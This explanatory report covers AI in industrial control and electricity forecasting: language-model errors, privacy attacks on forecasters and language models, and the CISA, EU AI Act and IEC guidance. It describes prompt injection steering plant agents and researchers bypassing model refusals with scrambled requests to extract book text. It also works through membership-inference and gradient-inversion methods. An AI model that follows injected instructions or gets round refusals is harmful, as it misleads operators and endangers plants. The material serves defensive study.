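Testers can measure guessing by taking the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. This rate is easy to misread because it doesn't reflect how much the model knows. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and 60% of the rest wrongly, while another answers 60% correctly and 10% of the rest wrongly. The first gives wrong answers to 6% of all questions and the second to 4%, although the second declines to answer more than a third of them. A control-room operator may still prefer the second, because a refusal, unlike a wrong answer,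 prompts someone to look up the value.

### Different answers to the same question

A model that answers correctly once may not do so again, and even rare errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. An agent that checks its work can do better, but some actions, such as draining a tank, are hard to undo.

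Much of the variation between answers comes from random sampling. Operators can switch this off, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The answers can still differ, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

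A language model's calculations involve an enormous number of such sums, with more digits but the same problem. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

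In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When they changed the software to add numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many requests it was processing, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

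An investigator can replay an incident involving a demand forecaster exactly, but for an agent on a shared server may need a complete log of what the model read, wrote and did. Fixing the order in which the server adds numbers would make replay possible, but it wouldn't make the agent's answers right, and a slightly different wording of the question could still change them.

### Agents on simulated equipment

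Song and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, used GPT-4 to control the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. At each step, the model received a description of the task, a few examples and the current readings as text, and a program applied the settings it chose. GPT-4 performed about as well as controllers trained for the task by trial and error.

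That is impressive for a model with no special training, and today's models are much more capable. But buildings warm up slowly, and a poor setting mostly wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable. Average performance in such a test is weak evidence about rare, dangerous errors, and the simulation contained no hostile messages.

Language models are too slow to replace the controllers that adjust a plant's valves. An agent is better suited to work near the top of the control hierarchy, where it can search manuals, summarise alarms and propose set-points. Official guidance advises against using language models for safety decisions. An agent with read-only access can still mislead the operator if it follows an injected instruction, but it can't operate a pump.

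If the agent is allowed to change set-points, a fixed program can reject any value outside chosen limits. The choice of limits matters because fabricated values are usually plausible. For example, a tank's level might safely vary between 2 and 4 metres, while the right level for today's demand is 3. If the program accepts values from 2 to 4, an invented value of 3.8 will pass, but the tank will remain safe. If it accepts values from 1 to 5 because the sensor can display that range, an equally plausible 4.5 will pass and endanger the tank.

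## Smart-meter and plant data inside trained models

A model can invent plausible values, but it can also reveal real ones from its training data. A demand-forecasting model may be trained on individual customers' electricity readings, and an attack detector on months of a plant's pressure and flow readings. Outsiders can sometimes recover part of this data from the model's outputs, or from the updates that devices send while training it.

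### What the readings reveal

A smart meter that records every 15 minutes gives a utility about 2,900 readings a month, while an old meter gives it one total. Each kind of appliance draws power in its own pattern, so an observer can infer from the readings when the residents sleep, eat and go out, which appliances they own and when they charge a car. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (2022) notes that the consumption data it analyses are so sensitive that the law forbids publishing them.

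A plant's readings are similarly revealing. Flow rates show how much it produces, and pump start times show its working routine. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries single out two kinds of plant data for protection. Engineering data, such as network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic, have lasting value to an intruder. Process measurements, such as temperatures and pressures, are short-lived, but the agencies warn that if a model trains on them, they may remain accessible for longer, "stored (statistically)" in the model.

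An important US ruling on household data is the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city of Naperville, Illinois, which runs its own electricity utility, took smart-meter readings every 15 minutes, kept them for up to three years and did not let residents opt out. A citizens' group sued, arguing that this was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

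The judges agreed that it was a search. The Supreme Court had already ruled that police conduct a search when they point a thermal camera at a home, and the judges found that meter data reveals at least as much. A camera shows only that something is hot, while years of readings could identify grow lights with much more confidence. The judges also rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data, since people have little choice about using electricity.

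However, they found the search reasonable. The utility's staff collected the data for purposes unrelated to law enforcement, nobody entered the home, and the city had promised not to give customer data to third parties, including the police, without a warrant or court order. Smart meters also save money and help restore power after a failure. The judges warned that they might decide differently if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. (The case ended before trial, so they assumed that the group was right about what the readings reveal.)

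EFF, a digital rights group, called the decision a landmark and the first on this question. The protection may not last. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, points out that the decision's reasoning applies only until smart meters come into general public use.

The ruling covers stored readings but does not address models trained on them. A utility could withhold every reading and still give a contractor such a model for forecasting. The privacy risk depends on what someone could recover from the model.

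### Why models keep rare records

Training lowers a model's average error over all records. The model can reduce its error on ordinary homes by learning a pattern that thousands of them share. An unusual home has no such pattern, so the easiest way to reduce the error is to fit that home individually.

Suppose a simple forecaster sorts homes into types and predicts each home's consumption at 3 am as the average for its type. One type has 1,000 homes that average 0.3 kilowatts. Removing a home that uses 0.5 kilowatts changes the forecast by only 0.0002 kilowatts, so the forecast reveals almost nothing about whether that home was in the data. Another type has a single home, whose owner charges two electric taxis overnight and draws 14 kilowatts. The forecast for that type is the owner's exact reading.

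A neural network has enough parameters to do something similar without an explicit list of types. Likewise, a language model that correctly gives a birthday it saw only once in training must have memorised it.

Repetition also leads to memorisation. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) cites studies in which attackers recovered rare training examples from language models, and others in which duplicates in the training data greatly increased word-for-word leakage. Records that resemble many others but are not duplicated are therefore the least likely to leak.

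### Testing whether a record was in the data

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that this can work with access only to a model's outputs. They attacked models trained through commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and one of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records.

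A strong modern version is a likelihood-ratio test. The attacker trains many imitations of the target model, called shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it. Each shadow model makes an error on that record, and the attacker fits one bell curve to the errors of the first group and another to those of the second. The attacker then measures the target model's error on the record and calculates

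Λ = (probability density of this error if the model trained on the record) / (probability density if it did not).

For example, suppose models trained on a certain week of readings forecast it with an average error of 2.0%, and models that never saw it have an average error of 3.5%. Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The target model's error is 2.5%, which is one standard deviation from the first average and two from the second. The ratio is therefore

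Λ = e^(−1²/2) / e^(−2²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5.

The probability that this record was in the training data is 82% if half of all candidate records were, but 4% if only one in 100 was.

Most candidate records are usually not in the training data, so an attack is useful only if it rarely mislabels these as training records. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of other records that it wrongly labels as training records). In the example, an attacker who labels every record with an error below 2.34% as a training record has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 75%. Picking 1% of records at random would give 1% for both.

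### Attacks on demand forecasters

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on two kinds of neural network, N-HiTS and the older LSTM. The networks learned from the hourly electricity consumption of 20 Portuguese customers. Each record contained 100 hours of readings and the following 20 hours, which the network had to forecast. The attackers could see only the forecasts, but they knew how the developers had trained the network. They trained 64 shadow models.

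In the "online" attacks, the shadow models were trained on data from the same pool of customers as the target, while in the "offline" attacks the attackers had data only from other customers. The table shows the best result among 16 variants of each kind, along with the result of an older method, the ensemble attack.

| Attack | Single records identified, at 0.1% false positives | Customers identified, with no false positives |
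|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.1% | about 5% |
| Online, against N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% |
| Online, against LSTM | 4.8% | 38% |
| Offline, against N-HiTS | 0.9% | 13% |
| Offline, against LSTM | 1.3% | 9% |
| Ensemble attack, against either | 0.02% or less | 0–9% |

Identifying a customer is easier than identifying a single record because the attacker can multiply the ratios from many records. If each of 100 independent records is 5% more probable for a member, the combined ratio is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Real records from one customer overlap, so they provide less evidence than this, but the gain is still large. Evaluations that test only single records can therefore seriously understate the risk to a customer.

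The figures for customers are less alarming than they look. Each test compared the 20 customers in the training data with 20 outsiders, and the attackers counted a member only if their score was higher than those of all 20 outsiders. With random scores, a member would meet that bar one time in 21, which gives the 5% for guessing. The offline results of 9% and 13% are the best of 16 tries, so they are hardly distinguishable from luck. The ensemble attack was no better than guessing. The online attacks clearly worked, but they need data from the customers whose membership is being tested.

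Johansson and colleagues call the customers households, but they kept only those with an average consumption of at least 50 kilowatts, on the lowest interpretation of the paper's units. Homes use far less, so the customers were presumably businesses or large buildings. The attacks also became weaker as the number of customers grew, and a real utility would train on many more than 20. On brain recordings, which differ more from person to person, several online attacks identified every patient whose data had trained the N-HiTS network.

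Membership inference may reveal little by itself, because the attacker already has the readings and learns only that the model was trained on them. That fact is not sensitive if a utility trains on all its customers, but it would be if the model covered only homes with medical equipment, for example. Successful inference also shows that the model's output differs for its training records, which means the model has kept some information about them that other attacks might extract.

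### Federated learning

Federated learning is meant to avoid collecting readings in one place. A server sends a forecasting model to every meter. Each meter calculates how the parameters should change to fit its own readings and sends back only that change, called an update. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and starts the next round.

An update can contain the readings in disguised form. Suppose a meter forecasts its next reading y from the current reading x with the model

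ŷ = wx + b,

where w = 0.5 and b = 1. The true readings are x = 2 and y = 3, so the forecast ŷ is 2. With the squared error (ŷ − y)² as the loss, the meter's update consists of two numbers:

- for b: 2(ŷ − y) = −2
- for w: 2(ŷ − y)x = −4

The server divides the second number by the first to get x = 2. It then calculates ŷ = 2 and uses the first number to get y = 3, so it recovers both readings exactly even though the meter sent neither.

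If the meter averages two records into one update, the server still gets only two numbers but has four unknown readings, so it cannot solve for them. But a neural network's update contains thousands of numbers, which may be enough to determine several records. To recover them, an attacker starts with made-up readings, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts the readings until that update matches the real one.

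*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack on electricity-forecasting models. The attack favours reconstructed readings that repeat daily and stay within a range that a second network predicts from the update. The paper measures error as the average gap between true and reconstructed readings, as a fraction of the mean of the two, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 2 is the maximum error.

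Each record in the London smart-meter data covered two days of half-hourly readings. When an update came from one record, the attack recovered both days almost perfectly from a simple convolutional network, with errors below 0.0001. On a more complex network, it recovered the second day almost perfectly, but the error for the first day was 0.19. With four records per update, the errors on that network were at best 0.47 and 0.25, so the attacker got only a rough outline of the readings. Another design, which used a recurrent network for both input and output, revealed only the general trend.

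In a test on the Portuguese data, adding random noise to the updates raised the error of Meijer and colleagues' attack from nearly zero to 0.59 for the first day and 1.18 for the second. But an older attack, which learned from noisy updates, still had an error of about 0.2 on both days. A defence that stops the newest attack may therefore fail against an older one.

These results assume a server that tries to infer private data, sees each meter's update separately and has similar data of its own. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some earlier attacks weakened substantially without their strong assumptions, and that combining defences helped. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that recover large batches or accumulate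 information over many rounds. Federated learning keeps the raw readings off the server, but without further protection the server may still be able to infer them.

### Extracting text from language models

A language model can output its training data directly because it is trained on text and produces text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. If a model began correctly, the researchers kept asking for more.

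For the first Harry Potter novel, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent scrambled versions of the request until one worked, which took 258 attempts for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025. Most experiments with the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel that is widely quoted online is also much easier to memorise than a maintenance log.

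Later work shows that such figures can mislead. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned (further trained) three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text, and report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts per passage, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by chance.

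The breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of this objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words covered only about 3% of a book on average, but there were exceptions. For one model, such runs covered 69% of the children's novel *Coraline*.

A better test compares text that was in the training data with similar text that was not, as membership inference does. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the open model OLMo 2 could correctly produce the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. The model did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages written too late to be in it, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation was just predictable text. To set a threshold with a known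 false-positive rate, the paper ranked the scores the way conformal prediction ranks forecast errors.

Many models reproduce very little of their training data. In tests for *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web pages, over 99% of samples produced at most six consecutive matching words. Extraction also works on data other than ordinary text. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (October 2026) recovered long DNA sequences from the published model Evo 2, using only its outputs. A company that fine-tunes a language model on its equipment manuals and logs should therefore assume that users might extract passages from them.

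### What differential privacy guarantees

Testing a model against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a trained model reveals. It requires some randomness in training, so the same data can produce different models.

Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

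P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

for every such D, D′ and S. A small ε means that the record hardly affects the odds of any outcome. The second parameter, δ, allows for a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.

This definition limits membership inference directly. Suppose D contains the record and D′ does not, and let S consist of all the models that would lead a particular attacker to say "this record was in the data". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. So

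true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The limit holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and knowledge of all the other records. The table shows the highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, assuming δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

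For ε = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit. The 99.97% comes from applying the same argument to the attacker's "no" answers, and it is no more useful in practice. The theorem therefore no longer rules out a successful attack at ε = 8, though it doesn't show that an attack will succeed.

The formula also gives a minimum ε from an attack's results. The attack in the earlier numerical example identified 75% of training records at a 1% false-positive rate. The ratio of these rates is 75, so the attacked model's ε must have been at least ln 75, or about 4.3.

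The definition of "one record" is especially important for smart meters because a household can contribute many records. If removing one record changes the odds by at most a factor of e^ε, removing k records can change them by a factor of up to e^(kε). A household with 100 records, each protected at ε = 0.1, is protected only at ε = 10. To protect households, a utility has to treat all of a household's readings as one record, which requires more noise.

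### The cost in forecast accuracy

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a modified training method called DP-SGD. At each step, the computer calculates how each record would change the parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no single record has a large influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the changes to hide the influence that remains. The same noise distorts the sum less when each step includes more records, so a large utility loses less accuracy for the same protection than a small one.

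Johansson and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the N-HiTS forecaster. At the highest noise level they tried, it increased the average error by 19% and reduced the share of training records that their strongest attack identified from 7.1% to 3.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

That is a substantial loss of accuracy for a modest gain in privacy. The researchers gave noise levels but no ε, so it is unclear what guarantee the forecaster had. It can't have been strong for whole customers, because the attack's true-positive rate was still 33 times its false-positive rate when each customer's records were either all in the training data or all outside it. That ratio implies an ε of at least about 3.5 for a customer. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* likewise reports extracting a social security number despite DP-SGD. A supplier's claim that a model was trained with differential privacy therefore means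 very little without ε, δ and the unit of protection.

The difficulty of protecting customers' privacy also depends on the forecast. An operator who needs only a region's total demand can train a model on totals, which one home barely changes. Forecasts for a single street or building need much more detailed data and cover fewer customers, so each customer is harder to hide.

### What an intruder could do with plant data

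Leaked plant data are a security problem as well as a confidentiality problem. An intruder who wants a tank to overflow needs to know its normal level, how fast it fills and when staff are likely to notice. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operating data in one place for AI gives intruders the means to cause more targeted physical effects.

A trained attack detector could help an intruder even if it revealed no individual readings, because it has learned which combinations of readings are normal. Attackers on the WADI water testbed were better at avoiding detection when they knew the detector, and a stolen copy would let an intruder practise evading it before an attack.

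Differential privacy does little to protect plant data. It hides the contribution of single records and is designed to preserve patterns that many records share. This suits a household forecaster, where the individual records are private and the shared pattern is harmless. In a plant, the sensitive information is the shared pattern, such as the normal pressure and the daily schedule. These appear in nearly every record, so a private training method would preserve them.

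Protecting plant data therefore depends mainly on controlling access to the data and the model. CISA and its partners advise operators to find out where their training data are stored and how suppliers use them, and to avoid giving sensitive data to externally hosted models. They also recommend a written policy on data use, since a supplier might otherwise train its own products on a customer's measurements. The attacks described above recovered electricity readings, book text and DNA, but not plant pressures, so the agencies' warning is still a precaution. It is reasonable because pressure readings form the same kind of sequence as meter readings.

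### Removing data after training

Deleting a customer's readings from a database doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model from scratch without them. This is easy for a small forecasting model, but so expensive for a large language model that developers look for shortcuts, such as training the model to suppress certain outputs or removing parts of it.

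Suppressing a model's output doesn't necessarily remove the underlying information. Liu and colleagues tested two public versions of Llama 3.1 405B, an early one and a later one trained to follow instructions. The early version reproduced much of the test books, while the later one reproduced almost nothing. After they fine-tuned the later version on Haruki Murakami's novels, it reproduced most of the memorised text, although the test books were by other authors. They measured this with the disputed five-word count, but Cooper agrees that fine-tuning can bring back text that a model seemed to have lost.

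*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) instead removes some of a language model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. It measures success by how many known training sequences the model still repeats word for word when it always picks the most probable token. A sequence that no longer appears under this test could still appear under another. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that when their own method fails to extract a sequence, this is not evidence that the model never memorised it. Some passages they tested had a probability as low as one in 10²⁷, which is too low for anyone to obtain them by sampling but high enough to show memorisation.

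A utility can prepare for deletion requests by training, for example, 20 forecasters on separate groups of customers and averaging their forecasts. It then has to retrain only one forecaster when a customer leaves. However, each forecaster learns from fewer customers, which makes it less accurate and, according to the results on population size, easier to attack. Retraining also does not change copies of the old model that contractors already have.

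## The rules for AI in industrial control

The advice to keep plant data away from externally hosted models comes from guidance on AI in operational technology, published on 3 December 2025. Nine agencies, including CISA, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and all actions taken under it are voluntary.

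The guidance is less strict than the Industrial News headline *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* suggests. But operators have few other sources of guidance, because the European Union's binding rules for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027 and the established industrial safety standards barely cover learned models.

### Four principles and a map of the plant

The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand how AI can fail and train their staff accordingly. They should consider whether a plant needs AI, since a simpler, established technology may do the job. They should set up governance, which includes deciding who is responsible for the model and testing it on separate equipment before using it in production. They should build in oversight and failsafes, so that the plant stays safe when the model is wrong.

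Much of this would apply to any new software. A less obvious problem is that suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI may give improper advice.

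The agencies use the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels, to show where AI is or could be used.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sensors and actuators | supply data for training models |
| 1 | local controllers | small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2 | supervisory systems for one process | models look for early signs of faults and alert operators |
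| 3 | site-wide systems, including archives of readings | models predict maintenance needs and recommend actions |
| 4 and 5 | business networks | language models and agents improve workflows, and other models analyse plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Some level 1 controllers already run small models, so a model's output does not always pass through a person before it reaches the machinery.

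The agencies' firmest judgement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can fabricate plausible data. By this standard, a language model may search a boiler's manual but should not decide whether the boiler is safe to restart. The line is harder to draw in practice, for example when an operator restarts the boiler after reading a model's summary of the alarm log. If the summary left out an alarm, the model influenced a safety decision even though the operator made it.

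### Reasons for the engineering advice

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no permanent connection back. A one-way link can enforce this physically, for example with an optical fibre that has only a transmitter at the plant end and a receiver at the other. An intruder who takes over the model through prompt injection or a stolen password then cannot use that link to reach a controller. But the link does not protect the exported data, and staff may still act on a false recommendation.

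Operators should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, because models can lose accuracy as equipment and production change. These thresholds are hard to choose when the model predicts rare events. Suppose a plant has four generator failures a year and its model predicts 90% of them. If the plant stops using the model after one missed failure, it has a 34% chance of abandoning a sound model in a given year. If the model has deteriorated and predicts only 60% of failures, the plant still has a 13% chance of going a year without a miss. A threshold on the model's inputs can trigger the switch much sooner, for example when a vibration reading falls outside the range of the training data.

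The agencies want people involved in critical actions because people can supply context and correct errors, and because regular involvement keeps them trained for emergencies. The agencies urge caution when AI directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. In such systems, a fixed limit or a second sensor can trigger a pause while a person decides what to do.

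Logs of the model's inputs and outputs allow investigators to reconstruct an incident. The model should have its own identity in these logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator who reads that "operator 4" closed a valve cannot tell whether the person or an agent using that person's account closed it.

Adding a model also creates new ways for a plant to fail, so emergency procedures need to explain how to bypass or replace the model. Operators can fall back on the older controls only if they have kept them in working order, which rules out removing a conventional controller to save on maintenance.

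### Letting a model stop a generator

The guidance includes a fictional business case in which a company wants a model to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The model recommends maintenance but does not control anything. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. It also requires false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for staff to act on them.

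The example lists only one risk, that a wrong prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. A missed fault could be more dangerous. If staff come to trust the model and inspect the generator less often, they may not notice the fault until the generator breaks.

Suppose the company now wants to let the model shut the generator down. False alarms become a much bigger problem because the model has to decide more often. If it makes one decision a day and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 decisions, there will be a false alarm about once in 274 years. If it decides every minute with the same error rate, it will stop a healthy generator about five times a year. The generator started with 100 hours of downtime a year, so the 25% target is 75 hours. Five unnecessary stops of six hours each would bring the total back to about 105 hours, leaving the company worse off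 than without the model.

The company could require a second signal before a shutdown, such as a high temperature from a separately wired sensor. If that signal is wrong in one minute out of 1,000, independently of the model, false shutdowns fall to about one every 190 years. But requiring both signals means missing more faults. If each independently detects 90% of real faults, both detect only 81%.

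Several other parts of the design have to change:

- **The data link.** A one-way link out of the plant cannot carry a shutdown command back. The model has to run inside the plant network, or the company needs a narrow return channel that can carry only a request to stop.
- **The existing protection.** The generator's conventional protective system should keep its own sensors and the power to stop the machine whatever the model's output. The model may add shutdowns but must not be able to block or delay one.
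- **The number of generators.** If ten generators use the same model, one faulty update could stop them all, which would be a common-cause failure. Fixed logic could let the model stop one generator and require a person's approval for any more.
- **The restart.** A person should inspect the generator and decide when to restart it, so that the model cannot repeatedly stop and start the machine.

Shutting down is also not always the safe choice, because on a cold evening with little reserve it may cut the power to customers.

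The company needs much stronger evidence if the model replaces the protective system instead of adding to it. For a rarely used protective function at SIL 2, the second of the four safety integrity levels, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100 demands. To show this by testing, each version of the model must handle about 300 real or realistically simulated faults without a miss.

*AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents an arrangement similar to the Simplex architecture that could suit the generator. Fixed logic limits the model's output, and a human supervisor, assisted by a separate monitor of the model's inputs and outputs, can switch to a simple backup. This could work when a bearing wears out over days, but not when the generator reaches a dangerous speed within seconds.

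Conventional protection already deals with excessive speed, which a fixed limit can detect. A model therefore needs authority to act alone only for faults that develop too quickly for a person to handle and are too subtle for a fixed limit to detect. A company should establish that its generator has such faults before connecting the model to the shutdown switch.

### Supervisors who lose practice

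The guidance relies on people to catch a model's mistakes, but CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills this requires. Suppose five operators share 100 generator start-ups a year, or 20 each. If a model takes over all but four, each operator performs fewer than one a year on average. The remaining four are probably the hardest, because the model could not handle them.

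To counter this, the agencies recommend training staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as temperature readings or their own senses, and writing clear procedures for when the output is invalid. They do not specify how often operators should practise manual control. In the example, reserving 20 start-ups a year for practice would give each operator four. The company would lose the model's help in a fifth of start-ups, so managers may be tempted to cut the practice when nothing has gone wrong for years.

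Survey evidence suggests that many plants already have weak manual fallbacks. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, argues that the ability to keep operating should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. The report cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as The IT Nerd noted in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, only 15% said that staff could safely keep critical processes going by hand beyond 48 hours. About a third (34%) thought their plants could partly manage it, and 40% had no answer, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026).

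These figures do not show that AI has eroded anyone's skills. The question was about running a plant without its central control system, but a plant that loses only an AI adviser usually still has its conventional automation. The 15% figure is more relevant to a cyberattack that disables both.

The survey also suggests managers are more confident than the people who would operate the controls. All the security chiefs who answered expected their plants to keep running if their office computer systems were fully compromised, 38% of them indefinitely and 62% temporarily on manual controls. The two groups answered different questions, and "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours, so both could be right. But few organisations have thoroughly tested their assumptions. Only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical checks, and only 58% of their exercises required plant managers and frontline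 staff to take part. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

Better explanations of a model's output might help less experienced staff to supervise it. CISA and its partners encourage operators to explore tools that provide such explanations, but call it an open question whether the tools are adequate for industrial control. An explanation may show that a vibration reading led the model to predict a failure, without showing whether the prediction is right. People can also override a model that is right because they don't understand why it is acting as it is. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a driver who is unaware of black ice and takes control because the automated car seems to be driving too carefully.

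### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike the joint guidance, is binding law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act covers providers who sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act sets extensive requirements for high-risk systems. According to Myklebust and colleagues, the high-risk systems concerning infrastructure are those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

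Under the 2024 text of the Act, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A model that shuts down a power station's generator before it breaks apart would presumably qualify. A model that only recommends maintenance might not, and an attack detector used only for cybersecurity would not, although both can affect how people run the plant.

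Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use and take suitable measures against threats such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs. They can use backups and fail-safe plans to make a system robust. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate for a model that can stop a generator.

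These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI that is embedded in a product or is a safety component of one.

Some systems may stay outside the rules for much longer, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start to apply until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies who benefits from this grace period. Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so a private plant could still be running an exempt model in 2040. Retraining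 can change every parameter of a model without changing its design, which raises the question of whether a retrained model would stay exempt.

The European standards meant to support the Act are also unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that a draft on computer vision was being revised after public consultation, while drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached that stage.

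### Industrial safety standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, sets numerical limits on dangerous failures, but engineers apply them to software only indirectly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that engineers measure the random failures of hardware, whereas for software they use more rigorous development techniques when the required safety level is higher. This approach assumes that careful design leads to correct behaviour. For a learned model, the design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A company could therefore follow every recommended technique and still have a model that misses a common fault because the training data contained no example of it.

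The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults but does not recommend it for SIL 2 and above. Myklebust and colleagues, two of whom work on safety standards, call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" in this area. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, states that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

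TR 5469 offers a way to classify AI by its role in a safety system. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged. The table applies its usage levels to possible versions of the generator model. (Levels B1 and B2 are for AI used only during development.)

| Role of the generator model | Likely usage level |
|---|---|
| decides, as part of the protective system, when to stop the generator | A1 |
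| checks the protective system's sensors for faults but makes no decisions | A2 |
| recommends maintenance, which affects how often the protective system has to act | C |
| is fully separated from the protective system and has no effect on it | D |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. This class can include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer has checked. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Deep neural networks probably belong to Class II or III. If the generator model is in Class III, the scheme has no accepted way to use it except at level D, so even using it to advise on maintenance could be a problem. Models at levels other than D may learn only during development.

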